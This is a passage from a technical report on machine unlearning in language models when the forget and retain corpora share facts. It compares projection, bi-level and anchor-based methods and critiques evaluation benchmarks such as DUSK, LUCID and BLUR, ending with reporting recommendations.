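When the same text is in both corpora, gradient ascent gives $g_f = -g$ and the prediction loss gives $g_r = g$. PCGrad then yields

$$\tilde g_f = -g - \frac{-\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g = -g + g = 0$$

No forgetting update is left, and the step trains the model on the text. SAGO does the same, because the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs at every weight. Both methods therefore keep shared content by construction, even with NPO, which changes only the length of $g_f$. That suits the *Courier*'s request to delete a source. But if a developer wants to remove knowledge about a pathogen, a paragraph that leaked into the retain corpus would protect that knowledge.

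However, the cancellation happens within a single step. With batches of four and 5,000 retain documents, the chance that a *Courier* article is in the same step as its copy is 4 in 5,000. In practice, projection protects what many retain documents have in common but does little for a fact found in only one. To protect the death toll, the developer should put a rival paper's report in the same step as the *Courier* article that overlaps with it.

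*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that in directions where the forget and retain gradients strongly conflict, any update that improves one objective must worsen the other, no matter how the gradients are combined.

### Letting the forget loss win

Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Bi-Level Optimization Approach for LLM Unlearning*, rank the losses the other way round. They argue that failing to remove sensitive information is unacceptable, while some loss of usefulness is not. Their bi-level method first asks which models minimise the forget loss f, and then picks the one among them with the lowest retain loss r:

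$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} r(\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta = \arg\min_\theta f(\theta)$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a toy example to show that adding the losses is a different problem from ranking them, but the difference is smaller than they suggest. The forget loss is f(θ) = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is lowest anywhere between −1 and 1, and the retain loss is r(θ) = (θ − 2)². The bi-level answer is θ = 1, the point in that range closest to 2. Minimising r + λf gives θ = 2 − λ when λ is below 1, and the same answer as the bi-level problem when λ is 1 or more. The practical advantage of ranking is that the developer doesn't have to find a large enough λ, which may change during training.

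A language model is too large to solve the inner problem completely before every update, so the method takes steps in the direction

$$u = \gamma\,\nabla f + \nabla r - \frac{\langle \nabla f, \nabla r\rangle}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}\,\nabla f$$

Each step of the bi-level method lowers the forget loss and, to protect forgetting, uses only the part of the retain gradient orthogonal to the forget gradient. PCGrad instead removes part of the forget gradient to protect retention.

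The effect on shared content also reverses. For identical text, the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient is zero, so the step only forgets. For a restated fact, we reuse the earlier split, in which the fact makes up 30% of each gradient's squared length. The table shows the net push on each part when both documents are in the same step and all weights are 1. Positive numbers mean the model learns that part, and negative numbers mean it forgets it.

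| Combination | Identical text | Restated fact | The forget document's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| PCGrad | +1 | +0.3 | −1 |
| Bi-level | −1 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

All three methods remove the *Courier*'s wording, but only PCGrad strengthens the model's knowledge of the death toll, and only the bi-level method removes it. Leakage can still do harm under the bi-level method. When a leaked document appears in a step without its counterpart, most of its gradient may be at right angles to the forget gradient, in which case the model trains on it almost as usual.

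The bi-level method with RMU's activation losses lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology to 26.9%, compared with 31.2% for RMU alone, and MMLU accuracy was almost the same (57.0% and 57.1%). With NPO's losses, the method lowered biology accuracy to 27.6%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 48.4%.

On MUSE's news setting, the bi-level method lowered the model's score for knowledge in the forget corpus from 63.9 to 29.0, compared with 33.1 for a retrained model. Its score for retained knowledge also fell, from 55.2 to 46.7. The Harry Potter setting tests shared facts more directly because its retain corpus is a fan wiki. There, a retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about the forget corpus, and the bi-level method scored 0. A score of 0 would be a success if the goal were to remove hazardous knowledge, but when the goal is to delete a source, it means the method also removed knowledge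 that the remaining data support. Gradient ascent and NPO also scored 0, so ranking the losses was not the only cause.

Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on WMDP biology. Gradient ascent with SAGO scored 26.0% on the hazardous questions and 54.1% on MMLU, while the bi-level method with RMU's losses scored 27.6% and 53.5%. Reisizadeh and colleagues had reported 57.0% on MMLU for the same bi-level combination. That 3.5-point difference between papers is larger than the gap between the methods, so the choice should depend on which loss should take priority. *CURE* (2026), on unlearning in recommender systems, rejects giving forgetting priority in models where both objectives are essential.

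### Protecting knowledge next to the target

Unlearning can damage knowledge that is in neither corpus but is very close to the target. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting harmless questions in prompts that mention a hazardous topic. A model unlearned with RMU correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity. They suspect that RMU pushes forget activations into a region that later layers can't interpret, and that activations from harmless prompts that mention the topic end up there too.

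Their method moves the forget activations towards ones that the model already uses for ordinary text:

1. It collects activations on retain text at one layer and picks 5,000 widely spread examples as anchors, which it keeps updating during training.
2. For each forget token, it finds the three anchors closest to the token's activation and weights them by closeness.
3. Its forget loss pulls the activation towards those anchors.
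4. Its retain loss, one layer higher, holds the activations on retain text close to the original model's.

On Zephyr-7B, Ling and colleagues matched the methods on direct forgetting and then compared them on MMLU questions with hazardous material added.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU, forget-related content inserted | MMLU, after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
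| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

RMU and RA² had similar scores on ordinary MMLU but differed on questions near the target. When Ling and colleagues reversed the force to push activations away from the anchors, biology accuracy hardly changed, but the score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the direction of the force. RA²'s advantage over RMU was smaller on MUSE's Harry Potter setting, where RA² scored 55.4 on retained knowledge, RMU 53.2, and a version of RMU with adversarial training 56.8.

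RA² also needs a clean retain corpus. If the corpus contains a leaked copy of the target, some anchors may lie where the target's activations already are, and pulling the activations towards those anchors would remove very little. In their main WMDP runs, Ling and colleagues used Wikitext, which is unlikely to contain such a copy.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues change the training questions instead. They argue that the retain corpus defines what the model should forget, because it marks where the target ends. Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and Steve Jobs's illness, with 25 facts to forget for each. Its retain questions have sixteen levels of closeness to the target, starting with other facts about the same subject. It also has questions that copy the form of a forget question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt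 took to run 100 metres, and questions that reuse its words, such as how deep the Challenger Deep is.

They unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B with SUITE and with a set that had only direct forget questions and related retain questions. The table gives the share of target facts that the model revealed under at least one phrasing of the question, and its average score on the retained questions.

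| Method | Facts revealed, thin set | Facts revealed, SUITE | Retained, thin set | Retained, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent, prediction loss | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Better data more than halved the damage from gradient ascent. It also made forgetting more thorough, partly because SUITE trains on reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. RMU produced almost no forgetting with either set. With the thin set, it affected the model's response to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the lower-case word.

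JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse forget questions and to match the original model's predictions on retained ones. As with the KL loss, the retain gradient starts near zero, so JensUn++ keeps rescaling the forget loss to make the two gradients similar in size. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same type, which helped every method Peleg and colleagues tried.

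The facts closest to the target remained the hardest to protect. With the thin set, every method scored 16% or less on other facts about Challenger, compared with 44% for the original model. After unlearning all four topics in turn with SUITE, JensUn++ scored 38.7% on the closest facts and gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 17.3%, compared with 44.0% for the original model.

A developer removing hazardous knowledge can build a similar corpus. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines neighbouring material, such as harmless biology papers for WMDP, with general text from Wikitext.

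### Choosing a method and watching the run

When asked to delete a source, the developer should give the retain loss priority, using PCGrad or SAGO, and put documents that state the shared facts in the same training steps as the articles they overlap with. Token weighting is a reasonable addition, since Yüce and colleagues found that their token scores also improved NPO and SimNPO. To remove hazardous knowledge, the developer should first filter the retain corpus, then use the bi-level method with RMU's losses, or RA² if users will ask many harmless questions about the same field. When the target is a few facts about a person or an event, graded retain questions probably matter more than the training method.

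Before training, the developer should set aside about a hundred shared facts from the overlap search and write each one as a new sentence that neither corpus contains. During training, the developer computes the forget loss and the retain loss every few dozen steps on these sentences and on a set of facts found only in the forget corpus. With gradient ascent on the forget set and a prediction loss on the retain set, the two losses on a sentence differ only in sign, so tracking one is enough. With NPO or RMU they can behave differently, so the developer needs to track both.

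When the goal is to delete a source, the prediction loss should rise on the unique facts and stay roughly level on the shared ones, but when the goal is to remove a hazard, it should rise on both. Wybitul and colleagues stopped each run once the forget loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained without biology, because further increases reflected general damage. A developer without such a model could set the threshold using the original model's loss on *Courier* articles published after its training data ended.

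| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| In a source deletion, loss on shared facts rises as fast as on unique ones | The update damages the whole subject, or the retain batches miss those facts | Pair the overlapping documents in the same steps |
| Loss on unique facts barely moves | Leakage, or a retain corpus so similar that projection removes most of the forget gradient | Search the retain corpus again and measure how much of the forget gradient survives projection |
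| Harmless questions that mention the topic get garbled answers | The model reacts to the topic's words | Add retain questions that use those words, or try RA² |

A stable average loss can also hide the relearning of some forget examples. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) split classifiers' retained examples into those close to the forget set and those far from it. They first raised the forget loss while holding the loss on the distant examples constant, then restored performance on the close ones with projected updates that should have left the forget loss unchanged. The average forget loss stayed level, but accuracy on the forget set climbed steadily. The updates had also restored performance on the forget examples most like the close retained ones, while the loss on the other forget examples rose enough to keep the average steady.

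Suppose ten forget questions each have a loss of 3, so the model gives each correct answer a probability of about 5%. If five of the losses fall to 0.1 and the other five rise to 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model now gives five of the correct answers a probability of about 90% each. Cheng and colleagues corrected this by penalising changes in the whole distribution of forget losses instead of only the average. A developer using any projection method can catch the problem by recording the loss on each forget question.

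## Scoring a model when the corpora overlap

Developers usually score a finished model on two sets of questions, and they want a low score on the forget questions and a high score on the retain questions. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. It works if every question clearly belongs to one set. When the corpora overlap, some forget questions cover shared facts, and some retain questions can cover material that the model should have lost, so the average score on either set can mislead.

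### Shared facts in the forget test

Jeung and colleagues scored unique and shared facts separately in DUSK. Their figures also allow a calculation of what a developer would see without that separation. The forget document describes 72 professors, of whom twelve appear nowhere else and sixty also appear in the retained documents. Suppose the developer asks the same number of questions about each professor and reports one average. If U is the score on the unique professors and V the score on the shared ones, the average is

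$$M = \frac{12\,U + 60\,V}{72}$$

The retrained model scores (12 × 5.2 + 60 × 98.3)/72, or 82.8, and gradient ascent scores 46.3. The scores in the last column of the table were calculated for this report, and Jeung and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 82.8 |
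| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Lower is better on a forget test, so all four methods appear to have forgotten more than the retrained model. TAU appears to be the best, although it damaged the shared facts most. Losing one point on the shared facts lowers the mixed score M by 0.83, while losing one point on the unique facts lowers it by only 0.17. M therefore rewards damage about five times as much as forgetting.

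Ranking methods by how close their scores are to the retrained model's doesn't solve the problem. RMU then ranks first, although it still scored 55.1 on the unique facts. Suppose a model had forgotten none of the unique facts, scoring 83.8 on them, and had lost about a sixth of its score on the shared facts, leaving 82.6. Its overall score would match the retrained model's 82.8 exactly, because the two errors cancel.

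The distortion depends on the share of test questions about shared facts. The retrained model scores 19.1 points below the gradient ascent model on unique facts and 47.6 points above it on shared ones. The two models tie when shared facts make up 19.1/(19.1 + 47.6) of the test, or about 29%. Below that share, the retrained model correctly appears to have forgotten more.

In the Ostrel case, only 600 of the 10,000 claims are shared, so a test covering every claim would distort the result only slightly. But someone writing 100 questions about a bridge collapse would probably begin with the date, the place and the number of dead, which every outlet reported. A short test can therefore contain a much higher proportion of shared facts than the corpus does.

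### Leaked material in the retain test

Overlap can also make a successful removal look like damage. Suppose a developer is asked to remove the inspector's home address and other private details, and draws 200 retain questions from the retain corpus. Ten of them ask about those details, which some forum threads in the corpus repeat. If the original model answered all 200 correctly, a model that lost only the private details would score 95%, while a model that lost nothing would score 100%. A developer who accepts a drop of at most three points would reject the first model and release the second, which still gives out the address.

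The developer should therefore put shared facts in a group of their own and decide, before scoring, what result the request calls for.

| Request | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Unique retain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a source | Low | High | High |
| Remove dangerous or private knowledge | Low | Low, if they belong to the target | High |
| Stop verbatim reproduction | High | High | High |

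When an unlearning request concerns verbatim reproduction, the evaluation also needs to test whether the model reproduces the text's wording. The model should score about as low as one that never saw the text, though that score is seldom zero.

### HANKER and LUCID

To write separate questions for each group, the developer has to know which facts both corpora support. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, introduced HANKER, a tool that finds the shared facts and writes forget questions about the rest. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, renamed it LUCID for publication at the AAAI conference. It works in three stages:

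1. Fact extraction. The program splits each corpus into passages, works out which words refer to the same person or thing, and runs REBEL, a model that extracts facts as triples. A triple names two entities and the relation between them, as in (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).
2. Removal of shared facts. The program deletes a triple from the forget list if the retain list contains the same two entities with the same relation.
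3. Question writing. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, receives each remaining triple together with the passage it came from and writes up to five questions with answers. The passage alone must be enough to answer each question, and each question must have only one correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues ran this on both settings of MUSE, whose own test has only 100 questions for each.

| Setting | Facts in the forget corpus | Facts left after removal | Share removed | Questions written |
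|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 31.7% | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 33.7% | 111,855 |

About a third of the extracted facts in each setting were therefore also in the retain corpus. This is unsurprising for the Harry Potter books, whose retain corpus is a fan wiki, but the overlap is almost as large for the news articles, which come from a random split.

#### What the shared facts did to the scores

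To measure how shared facts affect scores, Jiang and colleagues wrote a second set of News questions without removing those facts, which gave 126,224 questions instead of 69,609. They took the Llama-2-7B model that MUSE's builders had trained on both corpora and unlearned the forget corpus with MUSE's code and settings. They then counted memorisation cases, which are questions where the model's answer contained the reference answer's full word sequence.

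| Method | Cases with shared facts included | Cases with shared facts removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, KL loss | 13,298 | 3,702 | 72.2% |
| NPO, KL loss | 13,315 | 3,780 | 71.6% |
| NPO, prediction loss | 15,499 | 4,454 | 71.3% |
| Task vectors | 18,166 | 4,853 | 73.3% |

Removing the questions about shared facts cut the number of questions by 45% and the number of cases where a model gave the full answer by more than 70%, so those questions accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases. If the smaller test is a subset of the larger one, the models gave the full answer to 17% to 24% of the removed questions and 5% to 7% of the rest. Jiang and colleagues also counted cases with a more lenient measure, a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and that count fell by 58% to 59%.

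The uncleaned test also gave the shared facts extra weight. They made up 32% of the facts but 45% of the questions, or about seven questions per shared fact, which is more than the limit of five in the question writer's instructions. This may be because a widely reported fact occurs in several passages and each passage produced its own questions. If so, any developer who has a language model write questions passage by passage would get the same imbalance.

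Jiang and colleagues' results show that evaluations which do not account for shared facts underestimate unlearning, although they write at one point that such evaluations "may significantly overestimate unlearning effectiveness". The average ROUGE score on the forget questions was between 0.24 and 0.28 with the shared facts included, and between 0.20 and 0.22 without them. A higher score on a forget question means that the model remembers more, so the shared facts made the models appear to have forgotten less than they had. The abstract of the 2025 version has the direction right and describes inflated measurements of memorisation. Both abstracts also say that shared facts inflated ROUGE "from 19.7% to 26.1%". These percentages are the smallest and largest relative increases among the four methods, rather than a rise from one score to another.

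Removing the shared facts lowered every method's count by a similar proportion and did not change the order of the four methods, so either test would be enough for a developer who only wanted to rank them. The DUSK example went wrong mainly because it compared the methods with a retrained model, which Jiang and colleagues do not include in their tables. A model retrained without the forget articles would also answer some of the questions in the 3,702 cases left after gradient ascent, so their counts don't show how many of those cases are failures.

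The methods do poorly when measured against the model before unlearning. On the cleaned News test, the original model had 4,688 cases. Gradient ascent with a KL loss reduced that by 21% and NPO with a prediction loss by 5%, while task vectors left slightly more cases than before. Gradient ascent appeared to do much better on MUSE's 100 questions, where cases fell from 33 to 18.

Jiang and colleagues stress that their test finds up to a thousand times as many cases as MUSE's, but it has about 700 times as many questions. By the word-sequence measure, the original model gave the full answer to 33% of MUSE's questions and 6.7% of the larger test's. The larger test's advantage is that it covers more of the corpus.

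#### How far to trust the list of shared facts

Jiang and colleagues checked 100 random passages from each setting by hand. They judged 76% of the extracted News triples accurate, but only 61% of those from the Books novels, where facts are harder to extract from the narrative. Almost all the questions were clear, and 91% of the News answers and 84% of the Books answers agreed with the source passage.

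Wrong triples affect the removal stage most, because it requires an exact match. If REBEL extracts a fact correctly from the forget corpus but garbles it in the retain corpus, or gives a person's full name in one and only the surname in the other, the fact stays in the forget test. The true overlap could then be more than a third. Exact matching can also remove too much. Reports of two different fires might both yield a triple saying that a fire took place in London, and the program would treat them as the same fact. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that context can change what a triple means, and they call the removal an approximation.

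The questions can also ask about facts outside the triple. In the example Jiang and colleagues give the question writer, the triple records that Lent belongs to the Greek Orthodox religion, and one of the sample questions asks how long Lent lasts. The program never checked whether the retain corpus gives the length of Lent. A fact found only in the forget corpus can therefore lead to a question about a fact that both corpora contain.

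Comparing the two corpora also misses what the model learned elsewhere. In one of their examples, the model was asked after unlearning when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, and it still answered 1472. That date could well have been in Llama-2's original training data, so removing every BBC article from both corpora might not change the answer.

Jiang and colleagues also used their list of facts to examine MUSE's questions. They counted a fact as covered if both its entities appeared in the same question.

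| Setting | Facts covered by MUSE's questions | Still covered after removal of shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 193 of 24,763 | 102 of 16,912 |
| Books | 2,922 of 41,123 | 473 of 27,254 |

For the novels, 84% of the covered facts were shared with the fan wiki, compared with a third of all the extracted facts. That fits the suspicion that short tests favour well-known facts. However, the table counts facts, not questions, and two characters as prominent as Harry and Ron must be linked by many triples, so it doesn't show what share of MUSE's questions is affected. MUSE also compares each unlearned model with a retrained one, which corrects the general level of the score, but shared facts the model has lost can still cancel out unique facts it remembers.

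The cleaned test contains only facts unique to the forget corpus, and Jiang and colleagues leave testing on the retain side to future work. When the request is to delete a source, a developer who uses their method should keep the questions about shared facts and score them separately, because those questions are the only direct check on whether the model retained the shared facts.

### Questions that draw on both corpora

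Separate groups solve the counting problem, but they don't show how a system handles a prompt that involves two groups. If every question in a test clearly belongs to one group, a system can pass by recognising the group. Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this on TOFU with a filter that did no unlearning. It searched the question and the model's answer for the names of authors on the forget list and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. With the filter, the system refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and answered all the retain questions correctly.

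A published method, ECO, had a similar flaw by accident. It trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. Thaker and colleagues found that the WMDP classifier in the first version of the ECO paper relied on the introductory line that the testing software puts before each question. That line names the topic, and many of the retain topics include the word "college". Without the line, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing between two classes.

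Thaker and colleagues then put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. A retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and named the retained one correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both questions the same way. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question, while ECO answered both. Both models had scored well on the retain questions alone but did much worse when those questions were paired with forget questions. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, but its score on the retain questions alone was lower than theirs.

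### The BLUR benchmark

BLUR, from Hu and colleagues, extends the paired questions to four existing tests. For Harry Potter, it joins each of 200 questions about the series to a random question about other fiction. For WMDP, it joins questions on hazardous biology and chemistry to questions on seven college subjects. For RWKU, it joins questions about famous people to questions on unrelated subjects such as car brands. For TOFU, it builds the pairs as in the earlier experiment.

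Hu and colleagues score an answer by how much of the original model's answer it reproduces, measured with ROUGE-L. For a combined prompt, they compare the unlearned model's answer with the original model's answer to the retain question alone. These are their results for gradient ascent without a retain loss.

| Test | Forget question alone | Retain question alone | Retain question in a combined prompt |
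|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| WMDP | 0.122 | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| RWKU | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.092 |
| TOFU | 0.266 | 0.323 | 0.308 |

On three of the four tests, adding a forget question to the prompt cut the retain score by more than half. Hu and colleagues conclude that common unlearning methods do poorly on retained knowledge when a prompt contains both forget and retain material.

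That may be true, but the benchmark lacks the control needed to show it, because Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on combined prompts. Part of the drop may come from asking two questions at once, and one of their examples suggests that it does. Asked only for Euler's theorem, the original model gave a statement about powers of an integer modulo a prime. When the prompt also asked about a cloned piece of norovirus, the model began a different statement about the prime factors of a number. It had unlearned nothing, but its two answers share few words, so it would have scored badly too. If the test limits the length of answers, a combined prompt also leaves less room for the retain part.

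The scores for single questions are also hard to interpret. On Harry Potter, gradient ascent scored 0.291 on the questions it should fail and 0.311 on those it should still answer. Either it damaged both kinds of knowledge almost equally, or two reasonable answers in different words tend to score about 0.3. Scoring two separate answers from the original model against each other would show which explanation is more accurate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are far from perfect for these questions and that using a language model as a judge would be costly at this scale.

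BLUR also scores only the retain half of a combined answer, so a model that answered the forget question too, as ECO did in the earlier experiment, would score well.

Most of the combined prompts are still two separate questions. Hu and colleagues therefore wrote 50 harder prompts that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as one on how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A language model gave each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the absence of information about Harry Potter and one for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. With every method they tried, over 80% of the answers scored below 3 on the second rating.

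The ratings in this experiment also cover only unlearned models, and the original model was not reliable on these questions either. The original model's sample answer includes the claim that the One Ring "is not a physical object". A broken model can also get a high rating for forgetting. After gradient ascent, one model repeated the question several times and received 5 out of 5 for revealing nothing about Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer to some of these questions is unclear for a model that has unlearned only one of the two series.

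### Forget terms among the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow a cleaner experiment because the developer can add material about the target to a retain question without changing the correct answer. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget corpus. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The original Zephyr-7B was generally more accurate on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones, presumably because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out.

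The same change lowered the RMU model's accuracy by about 28 points, to near the guessing rate. A version of RMU with adversarial training, which its developers intended to be more robust, did worse than guessing. The original model improved on the same questions, so the fall must come from the unlearning. The fall also agrees with what Ling and colleagues later found when they put hazardous material in front of harmless questions.

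BLUR repeats the test, choosing forget terms at random from a list instead of using a single term. The figures are MMLU accuracy for models unlearned on WMDP.

| Method | Original options | One wrong option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| NPO, KL loss | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| RMU | 61.0% | 49.7% |

Only RMU lost much accuracy, and it lost 11 points instead of 28. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for the smaller loss is that RMU reacts more strongly to a term that appears throughout the forget corpus than to a rarer one. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and NPO lost little accuracy because they make the forget terms improbable, which makes the inserted option easier to reject.

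Unlearning can damage a model even if its score stays level when the names are inserted, because the names can make the answer options easier. On models unlearned on TOFU, inserting the names raised MMLU accuracy by about four to five points for every method. If the original model gains five points from the easier options and an unlearned model gains none, the unlearned model has lost some ability. BLUR's tables omit the original model here too, so a developer who uses this test should run it on both models and compare the changes.

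BLUR also includes a relearning test, in which further training on harmless text usually restored some of the removed answers, and text closer to the target generally restored more.

### What to report

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders specify exactly which data the model should unlearn, use more than one form of question, and hold back some questions from method development. When the corpora overlap, developers who publish unlearning results should also report the following.

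1. The type of request, and the score it calls for in each group of questions. The death toll counts as a success if it survives a source deletion, and readers can't judge the result without knowing that a source deletion was the aim.

2. Separate scores for unique forget facts, shared facts and unique retain facts, before and after unlearning, with the number of questions in each group. An even sample of 100 Ostrel claims would include only about six shared ones, so the developer should draw a similar number from each group, perhaps a hundred. For hazardous knowledge, the retain facts should include a set close to the target.

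3. The measured overlap, by grade and after cleaning as well as before, along with the search methods and an estimate of what they missed. In the Ostrel case, the developer would report 20 identical copies, 80 near-duplicates and 600 shared claims, and add that the search had found 38 of 50 planted paraphrases.

4. The cleaning rules. These include the thresholds and keyword lists, the model or person that judged each claim, how many documents left each corpus, and what happened to articles that mixed target and harmless text. A rule that removes shared facts from the test should be stated separately from one that removes them from the training corpora, since the two have different effects.

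5. A reference for each score. The best is a model retrained without the forget corpus, which is affordable when the developer added the forget text in a short extra round of training, as in TOFU and DUSK. Against that reference, gradient ascent on DUSK scored 19.1 points too high on unique forget facts, 47.6 too low on shared facts and 32.3 too low on unique retain facts. If retraining is out of reach, the developer can ask similar questions about *Courier* articles published after the training data ended, which shows how well the model guesses. For shared and retain facts, the original model's score is a reasonable substitute in a source deletion.

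6. The original model's score on every altered test, including combined questions and inserted terms, so that readers can separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of a harder or easier question.
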